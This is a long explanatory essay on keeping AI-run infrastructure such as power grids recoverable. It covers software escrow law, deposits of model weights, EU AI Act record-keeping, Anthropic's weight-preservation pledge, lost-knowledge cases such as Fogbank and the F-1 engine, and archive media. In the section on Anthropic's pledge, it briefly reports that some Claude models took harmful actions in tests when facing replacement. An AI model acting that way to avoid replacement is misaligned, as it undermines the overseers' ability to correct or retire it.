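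In *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a technology licence it had granted to Lubrizol. The court considered only whether both sides still had duties under the contract and whether rejecting it would benefit the bankrupt company, not the damage to Lubrizol. Under this ruling, a customer could lose the right to use its software and have only a claim for money against a company that could not pay. The judges accepted that this might discourage people from dealing with businesses in financial difficulty, but held that the law did not let them take that into account.

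Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. If the trustee rejects a licence, the customer may keep its rights to the intellectual property, including rights under a supplementary agreement such as an escrow contract, and may collect the source code from the escrow agent. The section preserves those rights only as they stood immediately before the bankruptcy filing. According to the Senate report on the law, the material must also physically exist on that day, so a customer cannot use the section to demand an update the supplier never wrote.

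Another part of the same law, section 365(e), generally voids "ipso facto" clauses, which change a contract just because one side has become insolvent or filed for bankruptcy. A term that releases the code "if the supplier files for bankruptcy" looks very much like one. In 2007, Raymond found no ruling on whether section 365(n) keeps such a term enforceable, although an American Bar Association committee had included one in a 1992 model agreement. Raymond suspected that some suppliers might prefer bankruptcy as the only release event, because they could contest it later.

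The customer faces other obstacles. A bankruptcy filing automatically freezes attempts to take the bankrupt company's property. In *Computer Communications* (1987), a buyer had to pay punitive damages for ending its contract with a bankrupt seller without asking the court. If the trustee keeps the licence and promises to perform it, the customer may have no claim to the code, even if it doubts the promise. The trustee may also sell the software. In 2003, an appeals court let a bankrupt landowner sell property free of a tenant's rights, and Raymond reports a lawyer's concern that courts could treat software customers the same way.

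Raymond advises tying release to events other than the bankruptcy filing, such as the trustee's rejection of the licence or a serious breach of the maintenance contract. An owner who depends on the software daily should choose events that come early, for example two missed deposits or a dangerous fault left unrepaired for a month.

Štorha's master's thesis, *Software source code escrow agreement and legal obstacles of its execution* (2020), concludes that escrow does not seem a viable way to protect a customer when the supplier goes bankrupt. This seems too pessimistic, given that Trans World got its code. SCL's *Shoring-up Escrow* also reports that releases by the British agent NCC Group rose 220 percent in early 2009, compared with similar periods the year before. Many failed suppliers probably have nobody left who cares to object to a release. The legal risk is greatest when the code is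 still valuable to creditors, as it would be if the supplier's AI ran power grids.

### What to deposit for an AI-run system

A deposit for an AI-run grid needs everything on Weigl and colleagues' list, plus several things that ordinary software does not have. The most important are the model's weights. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds.

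| Material | What people can do with it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the same model without the supplier | They need suitable computers, and the supplier may refuse |
| Training data and training code | Train a similar model, or look for the origin of a fault | Size, cost, personal data and other people's rights |
| Evaluation data and past results | Check that the deposited model behaves like the one in service | Tests may omit rare emergencies |
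| Surrounding code, settings and standing instructions | Put the model back to work in the same role | They change often |
| Tool connections | See which sensors the AI reads and which breakers it can open | Some lead to outside services that nobody can deposit |
| Operating logs | Find out what the AI did and when it began to go wrong | They grow every day, and the owner may hold only part of them |
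| Reasons for design choices | Judge which limits are safe to change | Often nobody wrote them down |
| Procedures from before automation | Run a simpler system by hand | They belong to the customer, who may have thrown them away |

The supplier may never have had the old procedures, so the grid company should deposit them itself, along with drawings of any manual controls it has kept. If the AI runs on the supplier's computers, the company also needs a description of that environment and a copy of its own data. Iron Mountain warns that a deposit for hosted software is useless without them.

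Getting the weights may be the hardest part. Raymond observes that suppliers accept escrow reluctantly, usually to avoid losing a sale, and especially when a small developer is selling to a large firm. A regional grid company buying from one of the largest AI companies is in the opposite position, and would have a better chance of getting the weights of a specialised model from a small supplier. If a model's weights are public, the company can keep a copy.

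### Running a model without explaining it

Suppose the grid company obtains the weights and runs the model on its own computers. The model discharges a battery two hours earlier than usual, and an engineer wants to know why. In a conventional control program, the engineer could search the source code and find a rule, such as "discharge early if the line is above 80 degrees", perhaps with a comment naming the accident that prompted it. The weights contain no such rule, and whatever the model learned about hot lines may be spread over millions of unlabeled numbers.

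In Raymond's comparison, a model's weights are closer to the meal than to the recipe. The training data and code are closer to a recipe, but following it produces another set of weights that is just as hard to read. An AI deposit could therefore pass a test of full use even if the owner still couldn't explain any of the system's decisions.

Having the weights is still much better than nothing. The engineer can replay the afternoon's data, lower the line temperature and see whether the model still discharges the battery early. A few hundred such experiments could reveal a pattern and help people detect errors, even if they never learn how the model computes its answer. Researchers can also examine the model's internal workings, though this takes rare skills and may not succeed. Anthropic built its older models and still has their weights, yet it acknowledges in *Commitments on model deprecation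 and preservation* (2025) that there is "still a lot to be learned" about them.

Retraining a large model to verify a deposit would usually cost too much. A tester can instead load the deposited weights, run the evaluation data through them and compare the answers with those of the model in service. This shows that the owner has the right model, which is a good reason to deposit the evaluation data even when the supplier withholds the training data.

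### How far behind the deposit falls

Suppose the supplier makes 20 changes a week to the grid's AI system and deposits a new copy every quarter, or 13 weeks. On the day of a deposit, the copy is current. Just before the next one, it is 13 × 20 = 260 changes behind. If a release is equally likely on any day, the copy will on average be half that, about 130 changes, behind. More generally:

average number of missing changes = changes per week × weeks between deposits ÷ 2

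If the escrow agent takes four weeks to test each copy before accepting it, the newest verified copy is another 80 changes behind, for an average of 210. With weekly deposits and no testing delay, the average falls to 10.

Keeping up with deposits is probably the toughest challenge for some developers, according to Iron Mountain's *Software escrow gets GitHub*. The company offers to take copies directly from GitHub, where programmers store their code. Automatic copying keeps deposits more current but can produce copies faster than anyone can test them. A reasonable compromise is to take a copy every week, compile each one automatically and have people run a full test every quarter.

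The average also counts every change equally, although most of the 130 may be trivial, while one may be a new safety limit for a transformer or a replacement model that alters every decision. Nor is the timing of escrow releases random, because a supplier that is running out of money is likely to stop making deposits before it stops trading. The copy may therefore be at its oldest when the customer needs it.

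### Documentation duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to keep some of this material even if no customer asks for it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the text as amended in July 2026. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026).

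Under Article 11, a provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation, quality-management records and any decisions by outside assessors available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Each member state must decide how the documents stay available if a provider based there goes bankrupt or closes. This requirement addresses the weak point of private escrow, though the protection will depend on what each state decides.

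These duties serve regulators. The documentation has to let an authority judge whether the system complies with the Act, which takes less information than rebuilding the system would. Article 18 gives customers no right to a copy, and its list of records does not include the weights. The ten-year period can also end while a grid company is still using the system. Providers must keep the automatic logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, generally at least six months, so the logs from when a fault began could be deleted while it is still developing. Article 10 does require providers to consider design choices and assumptions when they manage their data, which should produce a record of some of the reasoning that deposits tend to lack.

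The July amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets companies up to the size of a "small mid-cap", a category just above small and medium-sized firms, use a simplified documentation form. This reduces their work, but it may leave thinner records at some of the suppliers most likely to fail.

The other change strengthens Article 25, which applies when another company takes on the provider's legal role, for instance by substantially modifying a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. An owner's engineers would want much the same material after a release from escrow. But the original provider has to still be around to supply it, and can avoid the duty by specifying beforehand that others must not turn its AI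 into a high-risk system.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It retires old models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with their number. Storing the weights is cheap by comparison and makes it possible to bring a model back later.

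Anthropic gave four reasons for softening the effects of retiring models. In tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable. Researchers lose the chance to study old models. The reason Anthropic calls most speculative is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The company therefore also interviews each model before retiring it and keeps the transcript with an analysis of how people used the model.

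These reasons do not include insurance against lost understanding, though the concern for research comes close. The arrangement also lacks most features of escrow. Anthropic holds its own material, no customer is a beneficiary, and no event obliges the company to release anything. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, stopped working on Anthropic's own service on 30 November 2026. A company that had built its procedures around that model could no longer run it there, although the weights still existed.

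Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, keeping it available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic does not promise to do the same for other models.

Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights also lasts only as long as the company does, and an escrow customer would most need the deposit after the company is gone. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic could arrange for others to take over the weights in that case. A grid company would still need the right to use the weights and computers to run them on.

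## How much can be rebuilt from records alone

An escrow deposit and most of a recovery archive consist of records. The designers of a reserve can judge how much can be rebuilt from records by looking at past attempts to reproduce something that others had already made to work. Physicists have copied a new type of laser, an American weapons plant has relearned how to make a discontinued material, NASA engineers have revived part of a Moon rocket's engine, and British archivists have rescued an electronic survey from obsolete discs. Each group started with records but used more than records to succeed.

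### Copying the TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. These lasers need an electric discharge that spreads evenly, but in dense gas the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this in 1968 by sending the discharge across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to build up. It kept the work secret until early 1970, when it announced the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser.

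*The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, traced how the skill of building a TEA laser reached Britain. In summer 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to, and he later interviewed staff at the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. Building one was a fairly small project by the standards of physics. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

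Journal articles, preprints and internal reports were plentiful. Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, but none had got one to work. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one whose laser worked, or had sent someone to work there. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how he mapped involved a long stay of this kind.

Authors left some things out of their articles on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that they published enough to prove they had done the work but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Other omissions were unintentional. Physics Today's interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* describes a large capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The circuit diagram shows what the capacitor connects to, but not where to put it. A physicist working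 from the diagram naturally puts such a heavy object on the bench, which makes the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. A physicist who has seen a working laser builds a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

Some gaps were harder to fill because the people with working lasers did not know about them. A spokesman for the Canadian laboratory recalled noticing, only because of earlier experience, that another laboratory's success depended on a property of its transformer that everyone had thought unimportant. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, when they did not. A laboratory that took this seriously could not make the electrodes at all. Another British laboratory filed them roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister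 rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the misunderstanding wasted perhaps six months and £2,000, as much as the equipment for a whole laser.

Having complete information about the laser was not always enough to teach someone else to build it. Two of the failed attempts that people described to Collins involved learning from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. One British group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working model. It didn't work, they couldn't explain why, and they gave up.

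The study is weaker evidence than it first appears for what a reserve would face. Collins chose a new experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, so he says it is probably not typical. The laboratories were competing, so they hid things that the makers of a reserve would want to record. They could also phone for help, which gave them little reason to keep working from the documents. At most, we can conclude that people did not succeed from documents alone, and they might have done so eventually. Collins thinks someone could reinvent the laser without reading anything, and a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version.

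He also mentions a later article that was unusually complete, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory trying to follow it began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances. After the call, the laboratory changed the electrode material and hired someone else to do the machining. People who open an archive after its authors have died will have to settle such questions by experiment.

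Repeating another group's results can take many years. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, examined Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Western scientists did not manage to repeat them until 1999, about 20 years later, and Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

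Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. The weapons plants made it in the 1980s and stopped in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs those plants, began a programme to refurbish the warhead and needed more Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that NNSA had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, and the production facilities no longer existed, apart from a pilot plant that could make small amounts for tests.

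NNSA recognised this as one of the programme's highest risks and had a sensible plan. The agency would open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make.

NNSA did not follow the plan. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules that the programme's manager had no authority to settle. NNSA stopped funding work in the pilot plant after 2003 because other warheads had priority. When it resumed some funding in 2004, staff discovered that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, which was the kind of thing the pilot plant was meant to reveal. NNSA had dropped the substitute material in 2000 because the computer models of the time could not show conclusively that it would work in the same way, and the Navy strongly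 preferred Fogbank. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, although its own review of an earlier warhead programme warned that this assumption is often wrong.

In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue did not fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to the production problems, $23 million to developing the substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready until assembly could begin.

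Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead, published its own account in 2009. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* traced the trouble to an impurity that the old process had depended on and the modern process had removed. Nobody had realised the impurity mattered, so nobody had written it down. Comparing old material with new could reveal this, but better files or interviews with the retired staff would not have helped.

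The watchdog group Nuclear Watch draws a different lesson from the Los Alamos article. Its *Curating the Stockpile* notes that people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads, and says that recovering the process only required giving the work some emphasis. GAO's findings partly support this. The plant opened a year late, which almost exactly matches the programme's one-year slip, so poor management may account for most of the delay. But even the original schedule included two years and a new building for relearning something the plants had once done routinely. Both were needed because the capability had been let go, and the $69 million includes neither.

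### Studying the F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines lifted the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Nobody ever had a complete set of blueprints, according to The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle*, which calls the popular story that NASA lost them partly true and mostly misleading. NASA's contractors kept much of the detailed documentation at their own plants and had no duty to preserve it after their contracts ended. The special tools for assembling the rocket were scrapped.

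The engines fared better because somebody decided to save them. Rocketdyne, the company that built them, ran an F-1 Production Knowledge Retention Program, which filled twenty volumes. Its staff also taped interviews with the people who had designed and made the engines, asking which parts were hard to make and what tricks they had learned. NASA put five engines in storage, and others went on display.

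In 1992 Rocketdyne estimated that starting production of an improved version, the F-1A, would cost $315 million in 1991 dollars, including $100 million for four test engines and a spare. The original development had cost $1.77 billion, so a restart would have cost about 18 percent as much, although the figure apparently left out the special test stands. The company had some reason for confidence because in 1989 it had restarted production of a Delta rocket engine after a 21-year gap.

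However, Rocketdyne planned to use experienced people as well as the twenty volumes. It had counted 248 current employees with F-1 experience and another 76 retirees who would be available. NASA never ordered the engine, so nobody found out whether the estimate was right, and most of those people will have stopped working by now.

Around 2012, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center went back to the F-1 rocket engine, looking for ideas for a new heavy rocket. They were too young to have seen the F-1 fly and had little experience with engines that burn kerosene. SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013) describes how they pulled out the drawings and data packages and studied an engine that Marshall had kept. They then concentrated on the gas generator, which powers the fuel pump, because it was small enough to test in Marshall's laboratories.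 They took one gas generator from Marshall's engine and another, in almost pristine condition, from an engine belonging to the Smithsonian.

The team took the parts apart, cleaned them and 3D-scanned them to make new computer drawings. *Resurrecting the F-1* (Gradl and Black, 2012), an engineering conference paper, describes this scanning work. The team also 3D-printed some new metal parts for the test. In January 2013 they fired the gas generator, which produced about 31,000 pounds of thrust.

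According to NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center*, instruments on the test stand recorded data that the old files lacked because nobody had collected it in the 1960s, and they recorded it in a digital form that suits computer models.

This success owed more to stored specimens than to stored documents. The engineers refurbished and fired a component that Rocketdyne's workers had made more than 40 years earlier. They didn't try to build an engine from the drawings. Building one would have raised all the questions about welding, casting and assembly that the taped interviews were meant to answer.

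### The BBC's Domesday discs

Sometimes the record is complete and people understand the subject, but they cannot open the file. In 1986 the BBC published a survey of life in Britain to mark 900 years since the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England. The project cost around £2.5 million, and about a million people contributed, many of them schoolchildren who wrote about their own neighbourhoods.

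The results went onto two large laser discs in a format made for the purpose. Reading them required a special Philips player connected to a BBC microcomputer. The equipment was expensive, few schools or libraries bought it, and the format fell out of use. By 2002 working players were rare, but historians could still read the original parchment from 1086.

The rescue was possible because, after only 16 years, researchers on CAMiLEON, a project of the universities of Leeds and Michigan, still had access to a player and could copy the data off a disc. They then wrote an emulator, a program that makes a modern computer behave like an old one, and showed it running the original Domesday software in December 2002. Others went back to the BBC's master videotapes for better copies of the pictures. A programmer put a version of one disc on the web in 2004, but it went offline in 2008 after he died.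 The BBC itself published much of the material online in 2011.

If everyone had waited another 30 years, they would have had to build a player before they could read anything, and the instructions for building it might also have been on a disc. The 2008 episode also shows that a rescue may not last, because a record maintained by one enthusiast can be lost when that person stops maintaining it.

### Can a technology be uninvented?

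In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use this kind of evidence to argue that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. They dispute the common view that the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. The physics is in textbooks, but designing a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which exists only in the people who have it. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, that knowledge would die with its holders, and anyone who later wanted the weapons would have to go through something like the original invention again.

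Part of their evidence is that the founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the job in 1942, even though they already understood most of the physics. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that the first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from extra work the laboratory took on, but much came from practical engineering that had looked simple in advance.

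The other part is what happened to countries that tried to copy the result. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the argument, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in 1945. Soviet physicists, who were among the best in Europe, set out simply to copy it, and Stalin gave the work top priority. It took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also tried to copy it, with help from scientists who had worked on the American project, but it too took longer than the Americans and ended up with a noticeably different design.

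These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to create an industry to produce the nuclear material in a country that the war had wrecked, and that would have taken years even with the American designers' help. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention this effort themselves, and concede that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

One objection is that people who rebuild a technology later have advantages over its inventors, because they know it is possible and have better tools.

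Knowing that something is possible keeps people from giving up too early, but does little to help them build it. The Canadians built the first TEA laser despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work, and nobody after them had to take that risk. The British laser builders knew that the laser worked, and the Soviet physicists knew that the bomb did, but they still had to learn how to build them. For NNSA, knowing that the plants had once made Fogbank did some harm, because the confidence it gave was one of the reasons for dropping the substitute in 2000.

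Better tools are a stronger reason to think that lost technology can be rebuilt. Marshall's engineers could scan a part in three dimensions and print a new one, and NASA later fired a 3-D printed gas generator on the stand where they had tested the F-1's. NNSA's substitute for Fogbank became a realistic option in 2007 partly because computer models had improved since 2001. But a more modern process also removed the impurity Fogbank needed. New tools change the process, and nobody can say in advance which accidental features of the old one mattered.

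The objection therefore works better for some goals than for others. Someone who wants a powerful rocket does not need a Saturn V. The Space Review points out that engineers today would not even want the original blueprints, since they have better welding methods, lighter alloys and computer-controlled machine tools. Progress helps much less when someone needs exactly the old product, as the Navy thought it did with Fogbank because the material had a record in nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi seem right about particular designs, but their claim is too strong when applied to the purposes those designs serve. People who lost a specific way of running a power grid could probably find another, but they might not do so before hospitals needed the power.

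In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) develops the uninvention argument into a framework for making disarmament hard to reverse by taking apart the materials, skills, meanings and institutions that hold a weapons programme together. A knowledge reserve has the opposite aim, so its designers could use the same list as an inventory of what to keep. Most archives preserve documents, but Ritchie would expect other parts of a programme to disappear first.

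### What to store besides specifications

| What to store | Where the need showed | For an AI-run power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Samples and working specimens | Fogbank's unnoticed impurity; the F-1 engines in storage | A copy of the model that runs, some of the sensors it reads, and their raw readings, errors included |
| Failed attempts | The exact copy of a TEA laser that never worked; the bad Fogbank batches | Schedules and settings that caused trouble, with what happened next |
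| Reasons, including which details do not matter | The TEA laser electrodes that somebody made from banister rail | Why each safety limit exists and how far engineers may move it |
| Recordings of people at work | The TEA laser's capacitor, which has to sit near the electrode | Film of a crew switching a substation by hand, wide enough to show where everything stands |
| Interviews before retirement | The F-1 tapes; the Fogbank staff who had already left | Operators describing their worst days, and what they check that no manual mentions |
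| A small plant that still runs | The Fogbank pilot plant | One district with manual controls that crews use |
| Machines that can read the records | The Domesday discs | Computers able to load the model, and paper copies of the manual procedures |

Interviews have the tightest deadline, and they cost little. An interviewer should ask, as Rocketdyne's did, what was difficult and what people did about it, because a general request to describe the job will mostly produce what is already in the manual. Interviews can capture knowledge that people never wrote down, but the Fogbank case shows that they can't recover what nobody knew.

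The TEA laser case suggests testing the whole collection by giving it to competent engineers who have never run the system, forbidding them to contact anyone who has, and seeing where they get stuck. Each question they would have asked those people points to a gap in the archive, to be filled while someone can still answer it. Escrow testers do this for software when they rebuild a program without its developer.

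All of this also applies to work that people did before the AI took it over, such as switching a grid by hand or dosing water from a chart. Some of the operators who knew how to do this work are still alive.

Recording experts works less well for work that no human has ever done, since there are no retired experts to interview and no crew to film. Collins found that everyone who successfully taught laser building had built a working laser. In a superseded field, only the AI has comparable experience, and it might teach well. Engineers could try to learn a small part of the job from it while it is still available and trusted, then do that part with the AI switched off. Whatever they can do without it is no longer superseded, and an archive can record it like any other skill. For the rest, the AI can write down reasons for its decisions, but engineers would need to test those explanations before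 relying on them, since a plausible reason may not be the one that produced the decision.

AI systems have one advantage over rocket engines, which is the supply of specimens. NASA had a handful of F-1s and could wear them out, whereas a grid company that holds a model's weights can experiment on as many identical copies as it likes. But the engineers at Marshall already knew what a gas generator was for and could interpret the scans because they were trained in combustion, while nobody has equivalent training for reading a large model's weights.

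AI-run systems may also depend on undocumented flaws, as Fogbank did on an impurity. Suppose an old temperature sensor reads two degrees too high, and the model was trained on years of its readings. An engineer who replaces the sensor with an accurate one could make the model's decisions worse, and nothing in the documentation would explain why. This is the reason to keep the raw readings and old sensors along with the weights, rather than correct the data and throw the faulty sensor away.

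## Building an archive for recovery after a collapse

NASA's engineers studied the F-1 engine in a working laboratory, with electricity, a budget and a 3D scanner. After a general collapse, people may have none of these and no one to ask for help. Anyone making a recovery archive has to decide who will read it, in what language and with what equipment, where to put it, how people will find it, and what they should learn to make first. So far, archive makers seem to have worked hardest on the storage medium.

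### The intended reader

In February 2020 GitHub copied every active public project on its site for an archive in Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. The copy came to 21 terabytes on 186 reels of film, according to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*. GitHub also wrote a guide for whoever opens the archive. It expects these readers to have computers "probably vastly more advanced than ours", but says they may have worse ones or "even no computers at all", in a passage quoted in IFLScience's *An Apocalypse-Proof Arctic Vault Has Just Received 21 Trillion Bytes Of Code*. In case they lack good computers, GitHub added the Tech Tree, a collection of mostly human-readable works on software, computers and the technologies needed to make them.

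People with better computers than ours would probably open the archive out of curiosity about the past. GitHub acknowledges in *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* that the archive's value may turn out to be mostly historical, which is one reason it archived so much. The historian Ada Palmer had pointed out that Renaissance historians have plenty of aristocrats' letters but would love to have ordinary people's shopping lists. People with no computers, however, have little use for millions of programs and need to know how to keep a well clean and make a pump.

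Memory of Mankind is a collection of ceramic tablets in a salt mine at Hallstatt in Austria. *How can MOM ever be discovered in the future*, written by the archive's organisers, argues that a future society should find it only once that society knows at least about as much as people do now, since it would have baffled people in the eighteenth century. The archive may one day be useful to historians, but it does not help a society that is trying to recover.

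The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), which advises governments on preserving the memory of buried radioactive waste, has to plan for readers even further in the future. In *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019), it admits that nobody can predict what they will want to know. Its working group imagined what its own members would ask about a waste site built by someone else, and collected the answers. The makers of a recovery archive could start the same way, with what they would want to know if the shops and power stations closed for good. Their most likely reader went to an ordinary school, or has parents who did, and owns hand tools and plenty of scrap metal.

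### The language

Readers a few decades after a collapse would still speak the archive's language, but they might not follow its jargon. Andra, the French agency for radioactive waste, prepared the records of its closed Manche disposal site with this in mind. It wrote a glossary, spelled out the acronyms and put a summary in each box of documents (Dumont and Martin, 2014, *The First International Decennial Appraisal of the Detailed Memory*).

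Over a thousand years a language changes enough to become hard to read, as Old English has. The usual precaution is to write the same text in several languages, so that a reader who understands one can work out the others. Scholars used the Rosetta Stone this way to decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs. GitHub put its guide on every reel in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Spanish.

The Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that promotes long-term thinking, took the idea much further with its Rosetta Disk. According to *Very Long-Term Backup*, one side of the disk carries the first three chapters of Genesis in 1,500 languages, with word lists and pronunciation guides. The other side has a short message in eight major languages, in letters that shrink until they are too small to read with the naked eye, to show that the reader needs a microscope. The disk could help people decipher languages,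 but it contains no instructions for making anything, so it would help a recovery only if people also had useful texts to translate.

### The medium, and the equipment to read it

The film in GitHub's vault comes from Piql, a Norwegian company that spent five years and €20 million developing it. Piql also founded the Arctic World Archive, which keeps GitHub's reels in a disused coal mine in Svalbard. Arctic World Archive's *Make a Deposit* says the archive became an independent foundation in 2025. Anyone can make a deposit. According to the archive, a share of a reel starts at €139, a one-time payment for storage that it promises will last a thousand years.

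Elsewhere, in *What “forever” really means in data storage*, the archive says the film will last more than 2,000 years under ideal conditions. Piql's managing director was more cautious in The Broadcast Bridge's *Film preservation for 500 years on film*, citing independent laboratory tests that supported at least 500 years and outside studies that predicted about 1,200 for films of this type. These are all predictions, because the film is less than a century old. Paper has a much longer track record. The Long Now Foundation points to a surviving paper book from about the year 256, and thinks good acid-free paper can easily last 1,000 years if people look after it.

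For recovery, it hardly matters whether records last 500 or 10,000 years. If civilisation collapsed in 2100 and took two centuries to recover, its records would have to last until 2300. Paper can last that long, and people can read it without a machine.

Microsoft's glass storage is the extreme case of a good medium that is hard to read. Its Project Silica team reported its latest results in *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage* (*Nature*, February 2026). A laser makes tiny marks in 301 layers inside a glass plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick, which holds 4.8 terabytes. GitHub's 21 terabytes would fit on five plates. One laser beam writes 25.6 million bits a second, so it would need about 17 days to fill a plate. The team now also uses borosilicate, a cheaper glass that is easier to write and read. The team's accelerated ageing tests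 suggest the data would last more than 10,000 years.

The glass is not yet on sale. Microsoft finished the research in 2025, and *Project Silica* (2026) identifies the laser as the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product. According to Microsoft's *Sealed in glass*, the intended customers are large archives and cloud storage companies that can afford special equipment to write and read the plates. A village without electricity could not run this equipment, so it could not read the plates.

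David Rosenthal, a specialist in digital preservation, explains in DSHR's Blog (2025) why new archival media tend to suit commercial customers. Companies archive data that is no longer worth keeping on faster storage, and they accept slower access in exchange for a lower cost. The engineers who design the media therefore have good reason to fit more data on each plate, but no reason to make the plates readable without electricity.

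| Archive | Medium and size | Claimed lifetime | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Arctic Code Vault | 188 reels of film since 2022, with about 21 terabytes of code | 1,000 years | A scanner and a computer for the code; light and magnification for the guide |
| Rosetta Disk | A nickel disk three inches across, with over 13,000 pages | 2,000 to 10,000 years | A microscope that magnifies at least 500 times |
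| Memory of Mankind | Ceramic tablets, up to five million characters each | Several ice ages | Magnification, and the technology to find the mine |
| Project Silica | Glass plates of 4.8 terabytes | Over 10,000 years | Special reading equipment and a computer |
| Andra's Manche records | About 11,000 documents on paper | At least 500 years | Good eyesight and French |

The figures for Memory of Mankind come from ZME Science's *Memory of Mankind*. The Rosetta Disk avoids one of the obstacles because its pages are tiny pictures, as the Rosetta Project points out, so readers wouldn't have to decode digital data. But they would still have to find or make a microscope. In 1998 the manufacturer promised a disk that would hold 350,000 pages and last for millennia. After eight years of work, the foundation produced one with about 13,500 pages, and nobody can yet check whether it will last that long.

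### Where to put it, and how people will find it

GitHub chose Svalbard because it is remote, cold and demilitarised by treaty. The reels lie 250 metres deep in a mountain, about a mile from the seed vault. The location suits an archive threatened by war or theft, but survivors in Brazil or India would need a ship, fuel and a navigator to fetch a reel. By the time they had those, they would already have recovered a good deal.

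Many copies in ordinary places would serve survivors better. The Long Now Foundation wants to scatter Rosetta Disks around the world so that at least one survives, but at $25,000 each it had made only a handful of the first edition. GitHub gave reels of its most important projects to three libraries on three continents, and its partners keep copies online. The cheapest option is the existing network of public libraries and bookshops.

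People also have to know that the archive exists. Alexander Rose, then director of the Long Now Foundation, told GitHub that an archive was doomed unless it was beautiful, because later generations would see no reason to keep it. In 2022 GitHub therefore put the reels inside an engraved 1,400-kilogram steel vault, so that even people who could not read the archive would see that somebody had thought it important.

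Memory of Mankind gives its supporters small ceramic tokens showing coastlines and the outline of the lake at Hallstatt, from which a reader can work out where the mine is. The reader has to reconstruct how the coast looked when the token was made, measure positions as precisely as satellites do, date the ceramic in a laboratory and search the salt with seismic instruments. The organisers also have a simpler plan, which they attribute to Claudio Pescatore, who had earlier started the NEA's project on memory. Grandparents would hand their tokens to their grandchildren in a ceremony, and token holders would meet every 50 years.

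### What to make first

A survivor who wants an electric pump needs a motor and a generator, and both need copper wire. Making wire from scrap requires melting copper in a hot furnace, which takes charcoal and bricks that do not crack. An encyclopaedia has articles on all of these, but in alphabetical order, so "alternator" comes long before "charcoal". The article on alternators is probably written for readers who can buy wire.

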